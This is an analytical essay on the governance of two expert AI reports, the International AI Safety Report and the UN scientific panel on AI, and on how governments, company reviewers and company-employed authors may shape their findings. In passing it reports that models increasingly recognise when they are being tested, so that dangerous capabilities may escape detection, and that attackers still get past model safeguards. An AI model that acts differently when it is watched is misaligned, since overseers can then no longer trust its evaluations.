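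The contributor page of the 2026 edition omits the United States from its list of countries without comment. The wording elsewhere makes the change easy to miss. The 2025 edition referred to a panel from 30 countries plus three organisations. The 2026 edition refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". This is correct because it counts 29 countries and three organisations together, but a hurried reader will probably take it to mean more than 30 countries.

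When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to sign the final version, though he said it had given feedback on earlier ones. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision, so there is no official explanation.

American officials may have disliked something in the report, or they may have wanted no part in any international statement on AI. The second seems more likely. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Common Dreams reported US opposition to global AI rules at the Delhi summit in February, and the US vote on the UN's own AI panel fits the same pattern. If officials had objected to only a few sentences, a dissenting note would have been an easy solution. Leaving altogether makes more sense for a government that objects to being on the list. This is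 only an inference, though, and a government that disliked the whole report might also have thought a note was not enough.

The US government's departure probably had little effect on the text. American officials had already commented on drafts, and Bengio's team may have made some of the changes they asked for. The report also kept American expertise, since nine of the 14 writers based at universities work at American ones. The writers may even have softened passages to keep the United States' support and left them that way after it had gone, though there is no public evidence of this.

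The report's standing probably suffered more. Most leading frontier developers are American, and the government with the most direct authority over them is no longer associated with the findings. The 2026 edition has a Chinese nominee and no American one, which gives sceptical officials in Washington an easy reason to ignore it. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". On the other hand, the report never bound any government, and the other 29 countries kept their seats. American legislators can still use it, but they can't say that their own government helped to advise on it.

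### Whether acceptance costs candour

A common argument about expert panels is that governments are more likely to accept a report if their own people took part, but that the writers then avoid anything a government would find hard to accept. Britain clearly wanted governments to accept this report. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* (2024) said that the panel would help build "a broad consensus", and quoted Bengio as saying that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". Panel members are also supposed to share and promote the findings at home, which gives them a reason to prefer findings that their ministers will accept.

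The official reply is that the panel "provided technical feedback only". This phrase appears in the October 2025 update, which the UK government's secretariat helped to produce, and in the 2026 edition, but not on the contributor page of the January 2025 edition. It appears next to a statement that neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy. If members only correct technical points, they have no reason to bargain over politically awkward sentences.

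But the report's publicists went beyond this description in their launch announcement on PR Newswire, which described the 2026 edition as "backed by" the panel. The American refusal is also hard to reconcile with a purely technical role. The United States declined to sign even though the 2024 rules include no signing stage, so at least one government seems to have treated a place on the list as an endorsement.

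Governments could be given much more power over the text than they have here. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed an advisory council for the UN's panel that could amend the wording of reports, with a two-thirds majority required for each change. The stated aim was to encourage political buy-in. The countries' nominees to Bengio's report cannot amend the text, whereas the climate panel's delegates approve theirs line by line. The nominees' governments therefore probably feel less bound by the result, and the writers probably feel less pressure to soften it.

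The little evidence available fits that expectation. Only one nominee is on record as asking for a gentler tone, and he had a note printed because he was still dissatisfied with the near-final draft. The 2026 edition calls current risk management techniques "improving but insufficient", which governments protecting their own record would not write. But the phrase embarrasses them only mildly at most, because it names no country and the techniques belong largely to companies.

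State-backed hacking is a better test of whether diplomacy affected the wording, since some of the governments on the panel have reason to care how it is described. In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues report that "state-associated groups" are using AI tools in cyber operations, but they don't name a state. The omission could reflect diplomatic caution or the need to summarize a chapter in a few lines. Showing that it was caution would require an earlier draft that named a state and the comment that led to the change.

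Nominees may also have influence that the rules don't mention. Britain provides the secretariat only until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home for the report, so the project's future depends on their goodwill. Nominees can't block a sentence, but they can hint that their governments might leave, and Bengio has to take that seriously after the American departure. That departure should also have reassured him somewhat, because the report still came out before the Delhi summit, as intended.

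Ministers can state their political views in the forewords, under their own names, without affecting the report's findings. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his in the 2026 edition to call fair access to computing power and data essential. The report's writers could not have made that recommendation, because they have to stay neutral on policy.

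## The International AI Safety Report: reviewers from companies and civil society

Bengio did not let companies comment in their own name on the May 2024 interim report. That month the UK government announced that the final report would "now take on evidence from industry, civil society" and others, partly to keep pace with the technology. Companies and civil society groups have since reviewed drafts of both full editions. These reviewers have less formal power than the countries' nominees, who can have a disagreement printed, but some know far more about the models.

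### Two rounds of review

For the 2026 edition, outside experts read early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the nominees, the senior advisers, the companies and the civil society groups. Bengio and colleagues write that the team incorporates comments "where appropriate", which leaves it free to reject any of them.

This order limits what a late reviewer can achieve. An expert who reads an early draft can point out a body of research the writer has missed while there is still time to rewrite the section. By the time a company first sees the consolidated draft, the team has already settled the topics and structure, so the company's comments are mostly about wording.

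Some company employees probably took part earlier, though. Bengio and colleagues thank 71 "informal reviewers" by name but don't give their affiliations. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, said on a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS that the team chose such reviewers for their expertise on specific sections (transcript in StationLM's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The 71 include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Kush Varshney of IBM. An official unfamiliar with the field would have to look up all 71 to find out how many work for companies.

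The UK government rules of February 2024 don't mention reviewers from companies or civil society, so they don't settle who should be invited, whether reviewers must declare their interests, or whether anyone records what the writers did with a comment. Principle 3 does call for an "open and publicly known" process. Its only exceptions are for government confidentiality and security classification, so commercial secrecy doesn't justify keeping the review private.

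### Eighteen companies

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 14 | 18, of which 11 also reviewed in 2025 |
| Largest Western developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chinese developers | Zhipu.ai | None |
| Civil society groups | 19 | 30, of which 18 also reviewed in 2025 |

OpenAI is the most important addition in 2026. LG AI Research and Naver, both South Korean, also joined that year, while Zhipu.ai, Shutterstock and the South African company Lelapa AI dropped out. xAI, Amazon, the French developer Mistral and DeepSeek are on neither list, although Bengio discussed DeepSeek's R1 model in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*.

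These gaps don't show that anyone kept the missing companies out. AI Forum New Zealand, a civil society reviewer, wrote that it was one of 80 organisations worldwide invited to contribute to the 2025 edition, which names only 33 reviewing organisations. Some of the 80 may have contributed in other ways, but many probably declined, missed the deadline or preferred not to be named. OpenAI may have been one of these in 2025, and xAI in both years.

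A company that doesn't review a draft can't correct mistakes about itself. Stephen Casper, who led the writing of the section on technical safeguards, said on the podcast that xAI could easily have prevented its Grok model from undressing people in images, and that it had not made this a priority or had perhaps wanted it to happen. If a draft had contained a similar claim, xAI would have had no formal chance to reply, although Dan Hendrycks, who has advised the company on safety, is among the informal reviewers.

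The 18 companies also have different interests in the report. Advai and Harmony Intelligence sell testing of AI systems, so they benefit if officials worry about untested ones. Hugging Face hosts open models, including, by Casper's estimate, roughly 8,000 that users have altered to remove their safeguards. It has a stake in the section on open models, and companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite stake, so their comments on that section might partly offset each other.

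The reviewers' biases are less likely to cancel out on whether voluntary commitments are enough. At least eight of the 18 companies have published a safety framework, a document describing how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. The International AI Safety Report assesses these frameworks, so those eight companies were commenting on an assessment of their own commitments.

### Thirty civil society groups

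"Civil society" on this list seems to mean any organisation that is neither a company nor a government. The list includes the Royal Society, which is a science academy, and RAND, which does much of its research for the US government. In 2025 it even included the Temporary AI Expert Group, which the Australian government had set up to advise it.

The oddest entry in 2026 is NASSCOM, India's National Association of Software and Service Companies, a trade association listed under civil society. Moving it to the company list would change the totals only from 30 civil society entries and 18 company entries to 29 and 19. But readers who see civil society as a counterweight to the industry will mistakenly count a group that represents the industry.

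An eight-member subcommittee of AI Forum New Zealand wrote the forum's comments on the 2025 edition. Six members came from companies or consultancies, including the telecoms firm Spark. The other two came from the University of Auckland and the forum itself. The subcommittee asked for more attention to the harms that biased algorithms and limited data cause Māori and other indigenous peoples, to languages with little digital text, and to privacy and intellectual property. These requests don't read like company lobbying, even though most of the members came from business.

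The forum also reviewed the 2026 edition, which dropped bias, privacy and copyright. Reviewers can ask the writers to treat a subject better, but they can't stop them from dropping it. Shutterstock, which licenses photographs and had a direct interest in copyright, was no longer listed as a reviewer that year. The list includes no trade union, although the report has a section on jobs.

Five of the 30 groups also employ one of the report's writers: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI led a chapter. Carnegie's website presents the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues as research by two Carnegie staff, the writer Scott Singer and the senior adviser Jane Munga.

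GovAI has other ties to the report. Clare is listed as independent in 2026, but he used to manage research at GovAI, and GovAI's staff profile *Stephen Clare* describes him as overseeing its research processes and programmes. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, and SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, are informal reviewers.

None of this is improper, and the people who commented for GovAI may never have spoken to Clare about the draft. But outside review is useful because the reviewer does not share the writer's assumptions, so comments from a writer's colleagues probably add less than the same number from strangers.

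There is no public account of how the secretariat chose the organisations. Governments may have suggested some of them. The 2026 lists include small groups from Rwanda, Kenya and Israel, three countries with seats on the Expert Advisory Panel. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) names four Australian reviewers immediately after the country's nominee, as if they were one national team. But a seat was not a condition, since Lelapa AI was chosen and its country, South Africa, has none.

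### What a company can correct, and what it can bend

A company reviewer can make the text more accurate in ways that nobody else can. The company's engineers may notice that a draft gives an old model's score or describes a safeguard that has since been replaced, and they may know what is about to change. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He had to add a separate note at the front of the report. OpenAI was not a listed reviewer that year. A reviewer from the company could have warned the writers, though its lawyers might well have told the reviewer not to.

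The writers can't cite a private comment. If a company's reviewer mentions an unpublished fact, the company can post it on its website, and the writers can then cite it with an asterisk. The review may therefore make useful information public, but only what the company chooses to release.

The same selectiveness affects corrections. Suppose a draft contains 20 factual mistakes about a developer, ten that make the developer look worse than it is and ten that make it look better. The developer reports only the first ten. The writers are right to accept these corrections, since they are all true, but the ten mistakes left in the published text all make the developer look better than it is. Civil society reviewers would report those mistakes too, but they usually lack the inside knowledge to spot them, though a rival developer might spot a few.

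This seems more serious to me than open pressure, because the text could be biased even if the writers behaved perfectly.

A company can also contest a finding, or accept it and argue about the wording. For example, Casper described tests in which specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute needed only minutes to get past the safeguards on earlier models, but about 10 or 12 hours on recent ones. A writer could accurately say either that determined attackers still defeat the safeguards or that defeating them has become far harder. A developer would prefer the second wording and some civil society groups the first, and the writer may not notice how much the last person to comment influenced the choice.

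### What the contributors say

Casper, who has given the most specific account of the review, said on the podcast that the designers of the process made sure writers did not have to accept feedback from industry or government. While working through industry comments on the first chapter, which covers capabilities, he found that one "very prominent AI organization" disliked a paragraph, but it "did not succeed in getting us to change it".

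This is good evidence that companies had no veto. It is little help in judging how often they persuaded the writers, because a contributor who wants to show that a report is independent will naturally mention a rejected comment. Casper did not name the organisation or describe the paragraph. Clare then offered to explain more about how the review worked, but the host said they had covered it and moved on.

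Casper also said the writers did have to incorporate feedback from some of the report's chairs, members and advisers. Under the rules, the senior advisers only advise. He was speaking off the cuff and may have meant the chair and the lead writers, but perhaps a senior adviser's comment is harder to refuse than the rules suggest.

Official descriptions of the 2025 review are somewhat inconsistent about industry influence. The UK government denied any such influence, but on the same page it thanked industry leaders for "valuable input" and said that the team had included feedback "where needed". Bengio's foreword credits company and civil society reviewers with making the report "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been", which, if true, means they influenced it. The government probably meant that no company could dictate a sentence, which Casper's account supports.

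### Claims that nobody outside can test

The reviewers' comments, the writers' responses and the consolidated draft are not public. AI Forum New Zealand published a summary of its comments but did not report what the writers did with them, and it described the work as confidential.

If a critic suspects that companies softened a particular finding, neither the critic nor Bengio's team can show whether they did. Outsiders also can't check how many comments each company sent, or whether writers accepted a larger share of comments from OpenAI than from the Ada Lovelace Institute. The numbers sent could be very uneven, because a large developer can assign several specialists and a lawyer to a draft, while a small charity may have one person who can spend an afternoon on it.

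The Australian department's summary of the November 2025 update, for example, lists as a key finding that companies' implementation of their safety frameworks can be mixed and that outsiders find the commitments difficult to verify. Ten weeks later, the 2026 edition's list of key developments said that industry commitments had expanded and that most initiatives remained voluntary, but it did not mention verification. A company could have asked for the milder version, or the writers may have left verification out to save space. The review comments on that paragraph would show whether a company asked for it.

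Some findings unwelcome to developers clearly survived review. The same list includes a warning that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Companies may have more influence through the evidence they supply than through reviewing drafts. Three of the seven key developments, on biological weapons, cyberattacks and safety frameworks, rely on what companies did or reported. Casper pointed out that a company may have reasons not to disclose an attack in which someone used its system. If it doesn't disclose the attack, the writers can't include it in the draft, so the company has no need to object to it during review.

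### Whether assessed companies should see a draft

One reason to show companies a draft is that the published literature is out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), summarising an expert workshop, noted that emphasising peer-reviewed research excludes the most current proprietary information, which the leading developers hold. Reviewers from those companies can at least tell the writers where the public record is wrong. Showing companies the draft is also fair, since the report may affect how governments regulate them. And an error that a developer could easily have caught would give it an excuse to dismiss the whole report.

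The main objection to company reviewers is that they have a financial interest in the result and correct mistakes selectively. Seeing a draft also gives companies time to prepare a public response before anyone else has read the findings. Writers may also hold back criticism if they hope to work for a developer or need its cooperation for their next study. Excluding companies from the review would not remove that last pressure, because they would still read the published report.

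The Oxford white paper *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed using insiders' knowledge differently, by letting up to three experts with industry ties join each of the UN panel's working groups of 15 to 20 members. Those experts would have a writer's powers, which company reviewers lack, but readers would know who they were and how many there were.

I think the companies should see the draft, but their comments should be public. The US audit office GAO routinely shows agencies its draft findings and prints their replies, often with a response of its own. The UN's climate panel publishes reviewers' comments along with the authors' answers. Bengio's team could do the same a few weeks after each edition, leaving out details that would help someone build a weapon. Some companies might say less if they knew the public would read their comments. They would probably hold back some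 useful facts, but also some requests they would be embarrassed to defend.

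## The UN scientific panel on AI: company employees among the authors

Six of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI work for firms that build or sell AI, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Every member is an author of the panel's reports, so these employees have a much stronger position than companies have with the International AI Safety Report. Companies can comment on a draft of that report, but its writers can ignore the comments.

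The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and they may add shorter thematic briefs. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, where members present the annual report.

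### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The open call for panel members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. He announced his 40 choices on 4 February 2026, and their terms began on 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

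The criteria gave Guterres a lot of discretion. He had to look for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. He also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, but the resolution set no quota for them. The Assembly then voted on his list as a whole, so governments could not reject individual names.

The resolution bars UN employees and allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The 40 members have 37 nationalities between them, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. But nationality is a poor guide to where members work. Eight members hold posts at American universities, and six of them are listed under other countries, including Iran, Latvia and Senegal.

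There is no limit on company employees as a group, so 20 companies could in theory have supplied all 40 members. This is odd, because protecting the panel from big technology companies was one of the few things governments agreed on. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel. Richer countries fiercely opposed the link, but independence from the companies was much less controversial.

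### The vote on the members

The United States, which was also missing from that month's International AI Safety Report, asked for a recorded vote on the list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 countries voted yes, the United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She objected to the panel's existence, and the UN's summary records no complaint from her about any individual. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, nevertheless serve on the panel.

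Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee. Its delegate said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including "managing a leading State-owned bank", and might have a conflict of interest. The nominee was Andrei Neznamov, whose title at Sberbank is managing director of human-centric AI, probably a smaller job than the delegate's wording suggests. Ukraine is at war with Russia and might have objected to almost any Russian nominee. But the delegate's point about an employer's interests applies equally to five other members, and the summary records no objection to them.

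Britain asked the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. The resolution contains no such procedures because, Oweke explains, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. Member states set these rules in a plenary for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, but the AI panel has to write its own.

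### What the public can read

During the negotiations, governments tightened the rule on disclosing conflicts of interest. A June 2025 draft encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts (United Nations, 2025). By 24 June, the draft required disclosure but omitted those three adjectives (United Nations, 2025), and the final resolution kept both changes. Candidates must disclose conflicts in their nomination and, if appointed, keep the information up to date. The rule covers only conflicts, not all interests, so a candidate who owns shares in an AI company must first decide whether the shares create a conflict.

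The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, but it does require that donations to the panel be "made public in the interest of full transparency".

The United Nations' *Panel Members* page has a short biography of each member but no declarations of interests. Two of the biographies, those of Haitao Song of China and Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico, don't name a current employer. A week after the panel released its first report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report contained no individual declarations of interests and no account of how members settle disagreements. They want the panel to publish both. Their article ends with a disclosure that Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that had recommended creating the panel.

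The panel has only partly answered Britain's request. The co-chairs have described their working methods in a speech, and the first report briefly describes the process. Neither the report nor the FAQ mentions written procedures that outsiders can consult.

The members' one formal promise, made as UN "experts on mission", is not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This would cover a manager telling an employee what to write, but it does little to stop an employee from writing what they already know the manager would like.

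### Six members with company jobs

| Member | Nationality | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | French | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | German | Meta | Research director |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopian | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Silvio Savarese | Italian | Salesforce | Chief scientist, also a professor at Stanford |
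| Andrei Neznamov | Russian | Sberbank | Managing director of human-centric AI |
| Román Orús | Spanish | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and chief scientific officer, also a professor of physics |

These six people have different stakes in the panel's findings. Tadesse develops projects with governments, charities and universities, and a paragraph on the dangers of frontier models would probably make little difference to his work. Savarese specialises in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and Salesforce sells them. Orús co-founded his company, so he may gain or lose personally if governments change how they treat AI firms. Oweke also points out that critics have accused some big American companies of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. An employee of such a company might reasonably worry about what happens after the report comes out, whatever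 the UN's rules on instructions.

Four more members have founded or run smaller firms. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of Ghamut, Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS, Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions and Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI. Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory. It is unclear from the biographies whether any of them still holds shares.

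An author can influence a report in ways that a reviewer cannot. If Meta disliked a paragraph about its recommendation algorithms, it could only send a comment as a reviewer of the International AI Safety Report. A Meta employee on the UN panel could offer to draft the paragraph, argue against a source in a meeting, or fail to mention an unflattering study that nobody else in the room had read, possibly without leaving a record. There is no sign that Nickel did any of this, and he may well have done the opposite and warned his colleagues about weak company evidence. Readers at least know his name and employer, whereas the company reviewers of the International AI Safety Report are anonymous.

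How much one author can block depends on what the panel means by consensus, and its members have described that in two ways. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) claims a "broad consensus" in its disclaimer and adds that no member has to endorse every point. But at the press launch on 1 July 2026, co-chair Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, called the contents "the minimum we all agree on".

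The number of members who must agree affects whether the company employees can block a sentence. Suppose all six opposed a sentence that the other 34 members wanted. If the panel needed 36 members to agree, it would drop the sentence, and if it needed 32, the sentence would stay. In practice the six would seldom agree with each other, since Sberbank and Google have little in common. But if the panel needed all 40 to agree, any one of the six could block the sentence alone.

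### Three months' work

The full text of the preliminary report is on the panel's pages on the UN website. The members wrote it quickly. They first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Ressa and Bengio as co-chairs. They spent three days together in Madrid in April, held more than 60 virtual meetings and published the report on 1 July. Ressa told journalists that the writing took about a month and a half.

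Bengio told the Assembly on 19 June how the panel worked, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members chose seven themes, such as economic implications and human rights, and ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no more say than the other members. After Madrid, the panel added an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent editorial decisions. All members could attend its weekly meetings too.

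This was a sensible way to get 40 strangers to write a report by July, and the open drafts gave members a chance to catch each other's biases. But seven groups drawn from 40 people would average about six members each, and one persuasive person has much more influence among six than among 40. The report doesn't list each group's members or the volunteer editors, so readers can't tell whether Savarese worked on the passages about agents or whether any of the company employees helped with the final editing.

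Outsiders had no formal chance to check the text. The panel describes its report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", and in June Bengio was still speaking of "potentially" setting up a way to do this. The resolution already allows the panel to consult experts informally, and some outsiders evidently helped, since Bengio's institute, Mila, announced that several members of its community had contributed. The report's staff list includes nobody from Mila, so it is unclear who they were or what they did.

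An outside reviewer would probably have found several mistakes. The executive summary says that automated chemistry laboratories have increased the "speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold. In the body of the report, the tenfold gain is in the amount of data the laboratories produce, a much weaker result. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared to 1945, but the later chapter gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, compared to 1940. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning unanimous.

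Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists from 40 contexts seek consensus, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the floor of the panel's concern and not the ceiling. She also said that the members had felt the pull of governments and of a field that industry largely funds, but she gave no examples. The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as agreement, but the report contains no dissenting notes, so outsiders cannot tell which findings the members toned down or who wanted them stronger.

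The company employees on the panel either accepted or couldn't stop some criticisms that must have been uncomfortable for their employers. The members write that assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill", and that algorithms designed to maximise engagement amplify polarising content. They also warn that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability.

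The report is more guarded about individual companies. A full box on chatbots and suicide describes the death of a 14-year-old boy without naming the company that ran the chatbot. A box on elections describes fake calls in the voice of "a sitting Head of State" without naming him, and another case without naming the social media platform involved. The omissions could reflect caution on behalf of the industry, but UN drafting habits seem the likelier explanation because the report treats politicians the same way.

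### Donors and UN staff

The Assembly asked Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources", so in practice it depends on donations. In its report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, but doesn't state how much each gave or on what terms. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but they want the amounts and conditions published. (Tech Policy Press, which ran their article, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.) At the June briefing, Bengio asked the governments present to keep funding the panel's retreats. The request was awkward because his job is to tell them unwelcome things, though it is hard to see what else he could have done.

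The panel's secretariat is part of the UN. Its coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, heads the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, one of the three bodies that reviewed the applicants. According to Oweke, governments were unwilling to give that office the job and preferred to draw on UN agencies more widely. Nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, including three from UNESCO and two from ITU. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters, which is a safeguard. The panel's findings also don't need UN approval.

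The UN's own interests are easier to find in the text than those of any company. The report starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" on risks of this scale. It calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and says a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help". UNESCO is the author or publisher of at least ten of the report's references. There are innocent explanations for each of these; UNESCO, for example, publishes a great deal on education and gender. But although governments barred UN employees from the panel to keep it at a distance from the UN, the report still seems fairly close to the UN.

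### Members' citations of their own work

The report has 386 numbered references, and at least 17 (about 4%) list a panel member as an author. The true number is probably higher, because many entries shorten the author list to "et al."

Bengio appears in five of the 17 entries, Bernhard Schölkopf of ETH Zurich and Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics in three each, and Qinghua Lu of Australia's national science agency in two. Alhanai, Anna Korhonen, Bilal Mateen, Rita Orji and Mark Coeckelbergh appear in one each. Bengio and Schölkopf appear together in one entry. None of the six company employees appears in any of them.

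The 4% figure seems modest, but it gives a passing mention the same weight as a central source. The 2026 International AI Safety Report is in the list twice, as entries 10 and 21, and the text cites it seven times. Korhonen's paper on languages supports five passages. Schölkopf's essay "The Fiction Machine", written with Léon Bottou, is the basis of a full-page box on why language models are fluent but often wrong, and the box includes the essay's diagram. Guterres did choose the panel's members because they are prominent in their fields, and a chapter on children's rights online would look strange if it ignored Livingstone.

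Mateen's case shows most clearly how an author can bring in evidence. He is chief AI officer at PATH, a global health organisation. The report states that studies in Kenya "demonstrated improved outcomes" when health workers had an AI system to support their decisions. The only source it gives for this claim is a May 2026 preprint with Mateen as first author. The study may be excellent, and he was well placed to know about it early. A panel with published rules on evidence could have told readers whether someone other than Mateen had judged the study good enough to include.

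Some claims have no references, including those in the paragraph on losing control of AI agents, Bengio's main concern. According to that paragraph, the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and current oversight cannot manage it. Other parts of the report cite research on AI deception, but counting references can't reveal a member's influence on a paragraph that has none.

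### GigaChat and a health assistant

Sberbank develops the GigaChat family of language models. The report includes them in a list of models from around the world, in a box on open-source AI. The table compares the sources for these models and any ties that appear in the members' biographies.

| Model and developer | Country | Source in the report | Panel member with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | United States | Research paper | Nickel, employee |
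| Gemma (Google) | United States | None | Barral, employee |
| Qwen (Alibaba Cloud) | China | Code page and technical report | Wang, founder |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (DeepSeek) | China | Two technical reports | None |
| HyperCLOVA X (Naver) | South Korea | Technical report | None |
| GigaChat (Sberbank) | Russia | Company blog post in Russian | Neznamov, employee |
| YandexGPT (Yandex) | Russia | Company blog post in Russian | None |
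| Sarvam AI's models | India | Model download page | None |
| Sarashina (SB Intuitions) | Japan | Model download page | None |

The sources for the Russian models are clearly weaker than the papers and technical reports for the Chinese, Korean and American ones. A company announcing its own product has little reason to mention its faults, and most readers of a UN report can't read Russian. But the Indian and Japanese entries are no better sourced, and Yandex is treated the same way as Sberbank although it has no one on the panel. The box also leaves out SEA-LION, a large open model from Singapore, although Leslie Teo, who leads its development, is a member. A list meant to cover every region would probably have included GigaChat anyway.

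The second reference to Sberbank is more troubling. In the chapter on health, the panel describes an assistant in "a national digital health application" as an example of AI that suits local conditions. The assistant reached 93% diagnostic accuracy when sorting patients, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". The text names no company, product or country. It cites a short article in a trade magazine, and readers can tell only from the article's web address that the assistant runs on GigaChat and belongs to Sberbank's health business.

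So the report includes a favourable comparison involving a member's employer without naming the employer. It is also strange that the report calls the rival system "foreign", since the UN has no home country and the system is foreign only from a Russian point of view. The phrase probably came from a Russian source or from someone who was thinking of Russia.

The reference list does not show who proposed this source, and nobody outside the panel can check. Neznamov, another member or one of the drafting staff may have suggested it, and Neznamov may not have known that it was there. If the panel had published declarations and a rule that members must step aside when the text deals with their employers, somebody would have had to notice the connection before July.

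Anthropic and OpenAI have no employees on the panel, but Anthropic is the listed author of four of the report's references and OpenAI of two. No reference lists Microsoft, Salesforce or Multiverse Computing as its author. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel warns about developers who assess themselves, then relies on evidence from those developers without explaining how it corrects for this. For example, the report states that AI developers reportedly generate 75% of their new code with AI, and the only source for this is a blog post by Google's chief executive. The International AI Safety Report marks company documents in its reference list with asterisks, but the panel's report does not.

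### What the mandate explains

The report gives a lot of space to languages, children and developing countries, and several members specialize in those subjects. Korhonen, Alhanai and Marivate work on languages or on AI for Africa, and Livingstone works on children. They may have brought their subjects into the report, but the overlap alone doesn't show that they did.

The mandate also explains much of this attention. In the same resolution, the Assembly told the Global Dialogue, which receives the panel's work, to discuss the cultural and linguistic implications of AI, human rights (which include children's rights) and the gaps between rich and poor countries. Any panel reporting to that meeting would have had to cover these subjects, and Guterres would have looked for people who knew them. A different set of members might therefore have covered similar topics.

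The members' influence may be easier to see in the choice of words. One section has the heading "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality". Ressa has said for a decade that without facts, truth and trust there is no shared reality, and she repeated it at the launch. The resolution doesn't mention disinformation. A panel with different members could easily have covered the topic under human rights, but it would probably have called it something else.

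### After the report

At the launch, reported in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres called the panel "fully independent" and, drawing his own conclusion from its work, told governments not to wait. Journalists asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to test new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized".

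The text sometimes makes recommendations without calling them that. It says that legal incentives "are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and it describes a move from policing content to regulating platform design as the "most urgent governance shift required". A technology company would be unlikely to write either, which is some evidence that the company employees did not control the drafting.

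The panel plans thematic briefs on subjects such as child safety, the environment and how well governance measures work, and its first full annual report is due in 2027. The General Assembly is due to review the wider UN agreement on digital cooperation in the session that begins that year, and it may then decide whether the panel continues. The members therefore have a reason to be cautious, whoever employs them, because they are writing for the governments that may make that decision.

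## The California frontier AI report: university authors chosen by a governor

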